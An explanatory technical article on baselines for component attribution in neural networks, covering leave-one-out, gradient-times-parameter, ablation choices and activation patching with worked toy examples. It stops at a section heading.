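# Leave-one-out, gradient-times-parameter, neuron conductance and internal influence as baselines for component attribution

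## What is scored, and what the scores should predict

Component attribution is an interpretability technique that helps explain how a trained neural network arrives at an output. It scores each internal part of the network for its share in that output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) groups it with feature attribution, which scores the pieces of an input, such as the pixels of an image, and data attribution, which scores training examples.

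Four fairly simple ways of computing such scores serve as baselines that a more elaborate method has to beat: leave-one-out, gradient-times-parameter, neuron conductance and internal influence. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) compared the four in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* to find out whether a method's scores, added up, predict what the network will do when many of its parts are switched off together.

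### Components, ablation and the output function

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts these weights, which are also called parameters. A component is a group of parameters treated as one unit. In an image network, it is often a convolution filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the image and responds to one local pattern. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, it may be an attention head (a block of weights that moves information between positions in the text) or a single row of a weight matrix.

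Nothing in the network dictates the grouping. One can cut the same transformer into whole attention blocks, into heads, or down to individual parameters, and the scores will be about whatever units one has chosen. Shah and colleagues worked with three image classifiers:

| Network | Training images | Component | Number of components |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 (small pictures, ten classes) | convolution filter | 2,306 |
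| ResNet-50 | ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | convolution filter | 22,720 |
| Vision Transformer (ViT-B/16) | ImageNet | row of a weight matrix | 82,944 |

(An appendix of the same paper puts the first count at 2,344.)

Ablating a component means overriding it, most simply by setting its parameters to zero, and then rerunning the network on the same input. A joint ablation overrides several components at once.

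To measure the effect of an ablation, we track an output function, which reads a single number from the network on one example. For classifiers, Shah and colleagues use the correct-class margin. The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. Suppose that for a photograph of a cat the logits are 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 1.0 for truck. The margin is 1.5. If ablating some filter lowers the cat logit to 3.0 and raises the truck logit to 3.2, the margin drops to −0.2, which is negative because the network now misclassifies the picture. The margin is now computed against truck instead of dog, because truck has the highest logit among the wrong classes.

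Let $f(z, A)$ be the network's output on example $z$ after ablating the set of components $A$, so that $f(z, \varnothing)$ is the intact output. Running the ablated network gives the value for any particular $A$. But a network with 2,306 filters has $2^{2306}$ possible sets $A$, a number with 695 digits, which is too many to run. This is the reason for seeking an estimate that needs only one number per component.

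### The linear estimate

A component attribution for the example $z$ consists of a score $w_i$ for each component $i$ and one constant $b$. The estimate of the output after ablating $A$ is the constant plus the scores of the components left intact:

$$\hat f(z, A) = b + \sum_{i \notin A} w_i$$

An ablated component contributes nothing to the sum, so only $b$ remains if every component is ablated. Ablating the set $A$ lowers the estimate by the sum of the scores in $A$. A component's score is therefore positive if it raises the output and negative if it lowers it. Shah and colleagues treat this as a special case of component modeling, a wider task in which the estimate can be any function of which components are ablated, such as a decision tree.

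The linear estimate is exact for some models. For example, a model might multiply three input features, with values 1, 4 and 2, by the weights 2, −1 and 3 and add up the results. The contributions are 2, −4 and 6, so the output is 4. Setting the first and third weights to zero leaves only the second contribution, so the output is −4. With the contributions as scores and a constant of zero, the linear estimate gives the correct output for all eight combinations of zeroed and unchanged weights.

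In a deep network, layers feed into one another through nonlinear functions, so the effect of removing one component can depend on which others are present. Shah and colleagues concede that it is unclear in advance why fixed additive scores should work at all, and they defend the scores empirically, by how well they predict. *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) objects to additive scores for networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles that emerge from a collision, on the grounds that one score per component can express independent effects, but joint effects among several components need additional terms.

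Still, an advantage of this definition is that we can test the scores, whereas we have no way to measure a component's "importance" in the looser sense. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) faced a similar problem with scores for input features in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. In every empirical test they could think of, a strange result could be due to an odd network, a faulty attribution method, or an artefact of disturbing the input, so they turned to axioms instead. We can check a component attribution in the sense of Shah and colleagues by comparing two numbers, $\hat f(z, A)$ and $f(z, A)$. This check is less general, since scores that fail it are bad predictors of ablations but may still be useful for other purposes.

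### The four baselines

Shah and colleagues describe two of their baselines as natural and two as adapted from earlier work.

Leave-one-out ablates one component, records how much the output changes, then restores the component and moves to the next. (The name has an older use in data attribution, where it means removing one training example and retraining the model. Component ablation involves no retraining.) Gradient-times-parameter estimates the same change from the gradient of the output at the intact network, without ablating the component.

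Neuron conductance and internal influence are adapted from research on individual neurons. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) introduced neuron conductance, which measures how much of the input's attribution flows through a particular hidden unit. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) introduced internal influence, which is the slope of the output with respect to a hidden unit, averaged over a chosen set of inputs.

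Shah and colleagues adapted conductance and internal influence by using the scores as the coefficients $w_i$ of a linear estimate that predicts the results of joint ablations. Neither score was introduced for this purpose. Leino and colleagues used internal influence to find the neurons behind a behaviour, so that they could visualise what those neurons respond to. In one example, the output function was the difference between a network's scores for "sports car" and "convertible", and the most influential feature map (the grid of values one filter produces) highlighted the region with the car's top. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with ablations, but only of one filter at a time, and as one check among several. Shah and colleagues set the constant $b$ to zero for all four baselines, whereas their own method, COAR (component attribution via regression), fits both the scores and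 the constant to the outputs of many random joint ablations.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

All the baselines except leave-one-out use gradients. The gradient of the output with respect to a quantity is the rate at which the output changes when that quantity changes slightly. The quantity may be a pixel, a weight or the activation of a hidden unit (the number the unit passes on). Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes the gradients for all of them in a single backward pass, which takes less computation than running a separate experiment for every pixel or weight.

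A gradient is limited because it measures only the effect of small changes around the current input. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a method that used only this gradient would give $x$ no credit, even though the output depends on nothing else. Such a flat region, where the gradient is near zero although a large change in the input would alter the output, is called saturation.

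Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, begins by choosing a reference input that stands for the absence of information. For images this may be a black picture; for text, a vector of zeros in place of the words. (In the literature the usual term is "baseline", which would collide with the baselines that are methods.) The method then follows the straight line from the reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$, takes the gradient at every point on the way, averages, and multiplies the average for each feature by the distance that feature has travelled:

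$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output as a function of its input, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the actual one. In the flat example, with 0 as the reference input, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution to $x$ is their product, 1, which equals the full rise in $F$.

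The scores of all the features always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in $F$ between its ends, however $F$ varies in between. This property is called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues report that this takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

Methods that satisfy completeness can still divide the total differently. Consider the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with the input (1, 3) and the reference input (0, 0). Along the straight line from the reference to the input, $x_1$ is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients assigns 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Another method switches the features from reference to actual value one at a time, averages over both orders, and assigns ½ to each. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness because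 they sum to the full change of 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either one somewhat subjective.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The differences between the four baselines are easier to follow on a network whose every ablation fits in a table. Let it have one input $x$ and three hidden units,

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = x, \qquad h_3 = -5x,$$

and let its output be

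$$F = \min(h_1 + h_2,\ 1.5) + 0.1\,h_3.$$

The actual input is $x = 1$, and the reference input is $x = 0$, which gives an output of 0. The components are the three units' incoming weights, 1, 1 and −5. Ablating a unit sets its incoming weight to zero, which makes its activation zero.

Units 1 and 2 do the same job, and at $x = 1$ they together contribute 2 to a sum that the network caps at 1.5. Dhamdhere and colleagues use a similar one-unit example of saturation, although they print a maximum where the behaviour they describe requires a minimum. Unit 3 has a large negative activation but only a small weight on its path to the output, so it lowers the output by only 0.5.

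| Ablated units | $h_1 + h_2$ | After the cap | $0.1\,h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient for the input $x$ along the line from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$. Below $x = 0.75$ the cap has no effect, and the output rises at a rate of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Above that point units 1 and 2 can add nothing more but unit 3 still lowers the output, so the rate is −0.5. The gradient at $x = 1$ alone would suggest that the input lowers the output. The average over the line is 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × (−0.5) = 1.0, which equals the output's rise from 0 to 1.0. A rough approximation using four points gives the same result: the gradients at 0.125,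 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 are 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and −0.5, with a mean of 1.0.

Unit 3 is easy to score because removing it alone raises the output by 0.5 in every row where it is intact. A score of −0.5 describes this effect exactly.

Unit 1 is harder to score because the effect of ablating it depends on unit 2. If unit 2 is intact, ablating unit 1 lowers the output by only 0.5, since the cap was already removing half of unit 1's contribution. If unit 2 is ablated too, the drop is 1.0. No single score can match both effects, and the same is true for unit 2. In any linear estimate, the value for "none" plus the value for "1 and 2" must equal the value for "1" plus the value for "2", since each side counts every score equally often. But the true outputs sum to 0.5 on one side and 1.0 on the other. The errors in the four estimates must together account for that 0.5 gap, so at least one estimate is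 wrong by 0.125 or more, whatever method produced the scores.

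## Computing leave-one-out scores

Leave-one-out takes one run of the intact network on the example $z$, which gives $f(z, \varnothing)$, and one run for each component $i$ with only that component ablated, which gives $f(z, \{i\})$. The score is the difference:

$$w_i = f(z, \varnothing) - f(z, \{i\})$$

For the three-unit network above, this gives 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 for units 1 and 2, and 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 for unit 3. The scores add up to 0.5, half the intact output, so leave-one-out lacks completeness.

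With $N$ components, the procedure takes $N + 1$ forward passes per example, which is 2,307 for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, 22,721 for the ImageNet ResNet-50 and 82,945 for the Vision Transformer. The scores are specific to each example, so scoring the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 23 million passes. Ablating a filter in a late layer leaves all earlier layers unchanged, so one can avoid some of this work by storing their activations from the intact run and restarting from the ablated layer.

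COAR needs more ablated runs than leave-one-out. Shah and colleagues used 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 runs per example for the three networks, and leave-one-out takes about 5, 23 and 41 per cent as many. Leave-one-out needs few runs when the components are coarser. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) gives the count for attention heads as layers times heads per layer, which is 144 for the language model BERT.

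### The sign of the score

Shah and colleagues write the score with the opposite sign, as the ablated output minus the intact output. But they also define the estimate as a sum over the components left intact, and the two definitions are inconsistent.

In the small network, the printed formula gives −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 for units 1, 2 and 3. With a constant of zero, the estimate for the intact network is −0.5. Ablating unit 1 removes −0.5 from the sum and raises the estimate to 0, while the true output falls from 1.0 to 0.5. Ablating unit 3 lowers the estimate to −1.0, while the true output rises to 1.5. Using a loss as the output function does not help, because the estimate would then be of the loss and would still move in the wrong direction.

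One can either reverse the sign of the score, as in the formula above, or keep the printed score and sum it over the ablated components instead. Both give the same estimate up to a constant. Shah and colleagues almost certainly did one of these, because reversing every score reverses the sign of the correlation between estimated and true outputs, and their published correlations for leave-one-out are positive in all three networks. Their formula for gradient-times-parameter approximates the same difference, so it needs the same change of sign. COAR is unaffected because its regression fits the sign from the data. To raise the output on some examples, Shah and colleagues ablate the components with the most negative COAR scores, which is consistent with a score of intact minus ablated output.

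Other work uses both sign conventions. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) scores sixteen attention heads by the drop in a logit difference, so the two most useful heads get about +1.49 and +1.47. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) fits a regression to joint ablations of 1,152 heads, coding an ablated head as 1 and an intact one as 0. The most important heads therefore have the most negative coefficients, so ranking heads by importance requires reversing the sign.

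### What takes the component's place

Ablation replaces a component's contribution with another value. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the rest of the network. If a unit's activation is close to 10 on every input, the later layers have adapted to values near 10, and zero is an extreme value for them.

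Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, list the alternatives. Mean ablation replaces the component's activation with its average over a set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's activation on another input drawn at random. Other methods add Gaussian noise to the activation, or replace it with the activation from an altered version of the same input that lacks the relevant information (counterfactual ablation). Their own proposal, optimal ablation, uses the constant that gives the lowest average loss. They find this constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

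The small network shows how much this can matter. Suppose the inputs 0 and 1 are equally common, and we score the units at $x = 1$ as before. For optimal ablation, we measure damage as the squared change in the output, averaged over the two inputs.

| Ablation | Unit 1's activation becomes | Score of unit 1 | Score of unit 2 | Score of unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
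| mean | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| resample (average) | 0 or 1, equally often | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| optimal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Under mean ablation, units 1 and 2 appear useless. If we replace unit 1's activation of 1 with its mean of 0.5, the sum still reaches the cap of 1.5, so the output does not change. Unit 3 acts linearly, so its mean and resample scores agree.

The mean and the optimal constant must be computed over a set of inputs. With a single input, both equal the activation itself, so every score would be zero. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a head's activation into an average part and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. In the paper's preliminary trials, practical versions of mean ablation often failed to separate groups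 of heads clearly, and its main results use zero ablation.

Li and Janson measured the differences on GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". They ablated attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers between the attention layers) one at a time and recorded how far the predictions moved from the intact model's. For the median component, optimal ablation changed the predictions 11.1% as much as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. The ranking of the components also depended on the ablation method. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation perhaps the best of the earlier measures where it is available. Its rank correlation was 0.590 with zero ablation, 0.825 with mean ablation and 0.907 with optimal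 ablation.

Their explanation is that ablation has two effects. It deletes information about the input, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. When this happens, the later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Every constant deletes the same information, so if one constant does more damage than another, the excess must come from spoofing. On this reasoning, about nine tenths of a typical zero-ablation score in their experiment is unrelated to the information the component carried. The argument applies to averages over a task, not to the score for a single example.

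Some comparisons give smaller differences. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and tested its recall of facts. The MLP block in the first layer ranked first under both zero and mean ablation, although the size of the effects depended on the method. When Shah and colleagues halved the activations of the CIFAR-10 network's filters instead of zeroing them, the COAR scores were similar to the original ones and predicted the results of zero ablation. Agreement with mean ablation would have been stronger evidence, because halving an activation moves it part of the way towards the same zero.

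### Zeroing weights and zeroing activations

Most of the evidence above comes from work that overrides activations, whereas Shah and colleagues override parameters. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a typical activation method, multiplying each component's output by a gate of 1 or 0 and leaving the weights unchanged. In a transformer, the output of an attention layer is a sum with one term per head, and each term is the head's activation times its own slice of the output projection matrix. Setting either the gate or the slice to zero removes the same term, so the two kinds of ablation can have the same effect for attention heads.

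For convolution filters in a ResNet they do not. Each convolution feeds into batch normalisation, a step that rescales the filter's output $u$ as follows:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{u - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Training learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In evaluation mode, the setting for using a trained network, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are a fixed mean and variance that the network stored during training. ResNet convolutions normally have no bias term (a constant added to the weighted sum), so zeroing a filter's weights makes $u = 0$ at every position in every image. Batch normalisation then turns this zero into a constant:

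$$y = \beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

If $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\epsilon$ is ignored, the intact filter's output averages about 0.5 after batch normalisation. Zeroing the filter's weights makes that output constant, at 2.5 if the stored mean is −2 and at −1.5 if it is 2. A ReLU directly afterwards turns the −1.5 into zero but leaves the 2.5 unchanged. Zeroing the weights can therefore switch a filter off or make it pass a large constant to the next layer, depending on its stored mean.

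One can get a true zero by also setting $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to zero, or by applying a gate after the normalisation. Setting only $\gamma$ to zero leaves a constant output of $\beta$, which is roughly mean ablation. The network also has to stay in evaluation mode, because in training mode batch normalisation would compute a mean of zero from the zeroed output, and the constant would be $\beta$.

Zeroing a row of weights in the Vision Transformer causes a smaller version of the same problem. The unit's bias stays in place, so the unit computes this bias for every input. The small network has no biases or normalisation, so zeroing its weights gives zero activations.

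Even among activation ablations, scores depend on where the ablation is applied. A common way to zero out an attention head is to zero a block of channels in the attention layer's output. The output projection has already mixed the heads by then, so each block contains part of every head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this method with the correct one, zeroing the head before the projection, on a text-copying task. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. Noise in the correct scores doesn't explain this disagreement, since their rankings of all 144 heads on two halves of the data had a rank correlation of 0.974.

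### Activation patching

Shah and colleagues note that leave-one-out resembles activation patching, a standard method for finding the components behind a language model's behaviour. They see two differences: they intervene on parameters and they read a different output. (Its gradient approximation, attribution patching, similarly resembles gradient-times-parameter.)

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs. The first run uses a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The second uses a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but restores one component's activation from the clean run. If the answer "Paris" returns, that component probably matters for producing it. Leave-one-out does the opposite, damaging one component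 and leaving the rest intact.

Two common ways to corrupt the prompt are to replace the key words with similar ones, as in the Colosseum example, and to add strong Gaussian noise to the vectors that represent the key words. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored groups of neighbouring MLP layers to find where the model recalls facts. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with replaced words. In the GPT-2 small task about Mary and John, the two corruptions identified different sets of heads, whichever output Zhang and Nanda measured.

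Noise also gave head 0.10 (head 10 in layer 0) the wrong sign. This head helps the model detect that a name occurs twice, but with noise it appeared to hurt the answer. Zhang and Nanda found signs that the noise had disrupted the model's normal workings. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer place 58% of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they placed 26% on the correct name and 21% on the wrong one. Zhang and Nanda acknowledge that the evidence is tentative, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, replacing words gave a sharper peak than adding noise. Because these experiments restore activations in a corrupted run, the sizes of the effects do not carry over to leave-one-out. But the experiments show that the choice of intervention can change which components seem to matter and whether they seem to help or harm.

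### Margin, logit, probability or loss

The output function affects the scores as well. In the earlier example of a cat photograph, ablating a filter changed the logits for cat, dog and truck from 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0 to 3.0, 2.5 and 3.2. Reading four different outputs from these same two runs gives four scores for the filter:

| Output function | Intact | Ablated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct-class margin | 1.5 | −0.2 | 1.7 |
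| cat logit | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| cat probability | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| loss (minus the log of the probability) | 0.24 | 1.04 | −0.80 |

The loss score is negative because the filter lowers the loss, which improves the prediction. Li and Janson also measure a loss, but they subtract the intact value from the ablated one, so a useful component gets a positive score. Their loss compares the ablated network's predictions with the intact network's instead of with the correct answers. No ablated network can match the intact network's predictions better than the intact network does, so no component gets a negative score, even if removing it would correct a mistake.

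A component that favours one class and a component that raises every logit equally can both increase that class's logit, so this logit alone can't distinguish them. Zhang and Nanda imagine a head that makes all names more likely, which would raise the logit for "John" without helping the model choose John over Mary. They recommend using the difference between two logits, in which such a contribution cancels out. The correct-class margin has the same advantage.

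Zhang and Nanda advise against measuring effects by probability because it cannot fall below zero. Head 11.10 of GPT-2 small is known to hurt performance on the names task. In the corrupted runs, the correct name already had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. They counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant below about −0.027. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so probability missed it, but the logit difference detected it. Leave-one-out has a similar problem because probability cannot exceed one. If the intact network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98, ablating a harmful component can add no more than 0.02.

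Accuracy is an even cruder measure. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on an arithmetic task, so no ablation could lower its score. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, where an ablation could considerably reduce the model's confidence without changing the word it predicts.

### Whether ablation measures the right thing

A more fundamental objection is that ablation puts a network in a state it did not encounter during training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains why transformers are vulnerable to this problem. All components read from and write to a shared running total, the residual stream, so zeroing a component that is irrelevant to the task can change the input of a relevant later component and make it malfunction. The irrelevant component then appears important.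 In the paper's experiments on pruning a model to the parts needed for a task, more components had to be kept with zero ablation than with mean ablation. Zhang and Nanda raise the same concern about any intervention, including ablation, that gives the network's layers unfamiliar inputs.

Shah and colleagues agree that ablation systematically shifts the activations off-distribution (away from the values usual in training) rather than removing a component. They respond that component attribution aims to predict the change in output that this shift causes. If zeroing a filter's weights sends a constant 2.5 into the next layer, the effect of that constant is part of what the scores should predict.

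I think this answers the objection for prediction only. A leave-one-out score is the exact effect of one particular ablation, whatever route that effect takes through the network. But it may not equal the component's contribution to the network's normal operation, and Li and Janson's results suggest that the two can differ greatly with zero ablation.

The reply also requires the single ablations to use the same method as the joint ablations that the scores are meant to predict. In the small network, mean ablation gives units 1 and 2 scores of zero, which would predict no change from zeroing both units' weights. Zeroing them actually lowers the output from 1.0 to −0.5.

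## Computing gradient-times-parameter scores, and how they approximate leave-one-out

Gradient-times-parameter replaces the separate runs of leave-one-out with one backward pass, which scores all components at once.

### Deriving the score

Let $\theta_i$ be the list of component $i$'s parameters, and let $F(\theta_i)$ be the output on one example as a function of these parameters, with the rest of the network fixed. Ablation changes the parameters from $\theta_i$ to $\theta_i + \delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the displacement. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the output as if it continued in a straight line from the intact network:

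$$F(\theta_i + \delta_i) \approx F(\theta_i) + \nabla F(\theta_i) \cdot \delta_i$$

The dot means that we multiply each parameter's gradient by its displacement and add up the products. The left side is the ablated output and $F(\theta_i)$ is the intact one, so the last term estimates the change. The score is the intact output minus the ablated output, which reverses the sign:

$$w_i = -\nabla F(\theta_i) \cdot \delta_i$$

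Zero ablation makes the displacement $\delta_i = -\theta_i$. The two minus signs cancel, and the score becomes the gradient times the parameters:

$$w_i = \nabla F(\theta_i) \cdot \theta_i$$

Shah and colleagues omit the minus sign, as they do for leave-one-out. Other ablations change only the displacement. For example, halving the weights instead of zeroing them halves every score and leaves the ranking of the components unchanged.

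In a linear model, the gradient of the output with respect to each weight is the feature that weight multiplies. Multiplying the gradient by the weight therefore gives that feature's contribution to the output, which is exactly the leave-one-out score.

To compute the scores, one runs the network on the example, backpropagates from the output function, multiplies each parameter by its gradient and adds up the products within each component. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so scoring one example takes about as much computation as three forward passes, however many components there are.

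### The error of the straight line

The next term of the Taylor expansion describes how the slope itself changes as the component moves:

$$F(\theta_i + \delta_i) - F(\theta_i) = \nabla F \cdot \delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^\top H_i\, \delta_i + \text{higher-order terms}$$

For zero ablation, the leave-one-out score is approximately $\nabla F \cdot \theta_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_i^\top H_i \theta_i$ if the higher-order terms are small. Here $H_i$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to pairs of the component's own parameters. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) gives the same expansion for the change in loss from removing one neuron. Suppose a component has one parameter, $\theta = 2$, and the output is $0.1\theta^2$. The leave-one-out score is 0.4. The gradient is also 0.4, so gradient-times-parameter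 gives 0.8. The second-order term is ½ × 0.2 × 4 = 0.4, and subtracting it from 0.8 gives the leave-one-out score.

The error is small if the output changes nearly linearly as the weights move from their intact values to their ablated ones. Zero ablation is a large change to the component itself, since it sets every weight to zero, but the estimate can still be good if the component supplies only a small part of the next layer's input. This is one reason to expect better estimates for single filters or neurons than for whole layers. Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, the version of this method for activations, made this conjecture, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) in *AtP*.

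The accuracy of the approximation also depends on the output function. Kramár and colleagues point out that a difference between two logits may favour gradient estimates because it is linear in the logits, whereas a log-probability is nonlinear in them. The correct-class margin is also a difference between two logits, but the second logit can change. In the cat example, ablating a filter lowered the cat logit by 1.0, left the dog logit unchanged and made truck the strongest wrong class, for a leave-one-out score of 1.7. Even if every logit had responded linearly to the filter, gradient-times-parameter would have given 1.0, because the margin at the intact network is the cat logit minus the dog logit and its gradient does not depend on the truck logit.

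The second-order term is of little help in a ResNet. Convolutions, ReLUs and batch normalisation in evaluation mode make each logit a piecewise linear function of any one filter's weights, so the second derivative is zero except at the kinks where linear segments meet. The entire error therefore comes from kinks between the intact weights and zero, where a ReLU switches on or off or the highest-scoring wrong class changes. The Hessian at the intact network is zero whether or not such kinks exist. The Vision Transformer uses smooth nonlinear functions instead, so its Hessian contains some information about the error.

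### The same score from activations

A filter's score can also be computed from its activations. Suppose a filter has weights $w_k$ and no bias. At each position $p$ in the image, it multiplies the values $x_{p,k}$ underneath it by the weights and adds up the products, which gives the pre-activation

$$u_p = \sum_k w_k\, x_{p,k}.$$

Each weight affects the output through every position. By the chain rule, its gradient is

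$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_k} = \sum_p \frac{\partial F}{\partial u_p}\, x_{p,k}.$$

Multiplying by $w_k$, summing over the weights and swapping the order of the sums gives

$$\sum_k w_k \frac{\partial F}{\partial w_k} = \sum_p \frac{\partial F}{\partial u_p} \sum_k w_k\, x_{p,k} = \sum_p \frac{\partial F}{\partial u_p}\, u_p.$$

The left side is gradient-times-parameter, and the right side is the gradient times the pre-activation, summed over positions.

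Suppose a filter with two weights, 2 and −1, slides along the values 3, 1, 4. Its pre-activations are 2×3 − 1 = 5 and 2×1 − 4 = −2. If the output's gradients with respect to these pre-activations are 0.4 and 0.5, the pre-activations times their gradients sum to 5×0.4 − 2×0.5 = 1.0. The gradients for the weights are 0.4×3 + 0.5×1 = 1.7 and 0.4×1 + 0.5×4 = 2.4, so the weights times their gradients also sum to 2×1.7 − 2.4 = 1.0.

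If the filter has a bias $c$ that the ablation leaves in place, $u_p - c$ replaces $u_p$ on the right side of the identity. If the ablation also zeroes the bias, the bias adds its own gradient times $c$ to the score, and the right side uses the full $u_p$. The identity also holds for a row of a weight matrix in a transformer, where the positions are the tokens of a text or the patches of an image.

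The identity lets one compute a separate score for every image in a batch. The images share the same weights, so a normal backward pass gives only the sum of their weight gradients, from which one can't recover the score for each image. But each image has its own activations, whose gradients stay separate, and one can multiply these gradients by the pre-activations instead. The summed weight gradients are enough if one only wants the average score over a dataset.

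In a ResNet, $u$ is the value before batch normalisation, and this can change the sign of the score. In the previous section's example, a filter has a stored mean of −2 and an average output of 0.5 after normalisation, and zeroing its weights turns this output into a constant 2.5. Suppose the filter's pre-activation is −2 at one position, and the gradient there is 0.3. Gradient-times-parameter gives −2 × 0.3 = −0.6, because the ablation would raise the normalised value by 2.0. A gate that zeroes the value after normalisation would lower it by 0.5, so the matching score is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The two scores have opposite signs because they estimate the effects of different ablations.

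Attribution patching uses the same calculation with a different displacement. For a component with activation $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on a contrasting prompt, the estimated change in output is

$$(a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}.$$

This becomes gradient-times-activation when $a' = 0$ and the sign is reversed. The method takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. Exact patching would need a forward pass for each neuron activation. In an example from Kramár and colleagues, a 1,024-token prompt has 2.7 billion of these in the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla, counting each neuron once per token.

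### The small network

In the three-unit network, the output as a function of the weights at $x = 1$ is

$$F = \min(w_1 + w_2,\ 1.5) + 0.1\,w_3,$$

with weights 1, 1 and −5. The sum $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ is above the cap, so slightly changing either weight does nothing.

| Unit | Weight | Gradient | Gradient-times-parameter | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
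| 3 | −5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Unit 3 acts linearly, so its score is exact. Units 1 and 2 get zero because of saturation. Their second derivatives are also zero, so adding the second-order term would not change their scores.

A tiny change in the input can cause this error. At $x = 0.74$, the sum is 1.48 and the cap has no effect, so both methods give unit 1 a score of 0.74. At $x = 0.76$, the sum is 1.52, just above the cap. The leave-one-out score is still 0.74 (1.5 minus 0.76), but gradient-times-parameter falls to zero.

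Gradient-times-parameter can also overestimate an effect. If a unit contributes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w - 0.8)$ to the output and $w = 1$, removing the unit lowers the output by 0.2. The gradient at $w = 1$ is 1, so gradient-times-parameter gives 1.0, five times the actual effect. The score is too high because it assumes the gradient stays at 1 all the way to $w = 0$, but the gradient is zero below $w = 0.8$.

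### Averaging the gradient along the ablation path

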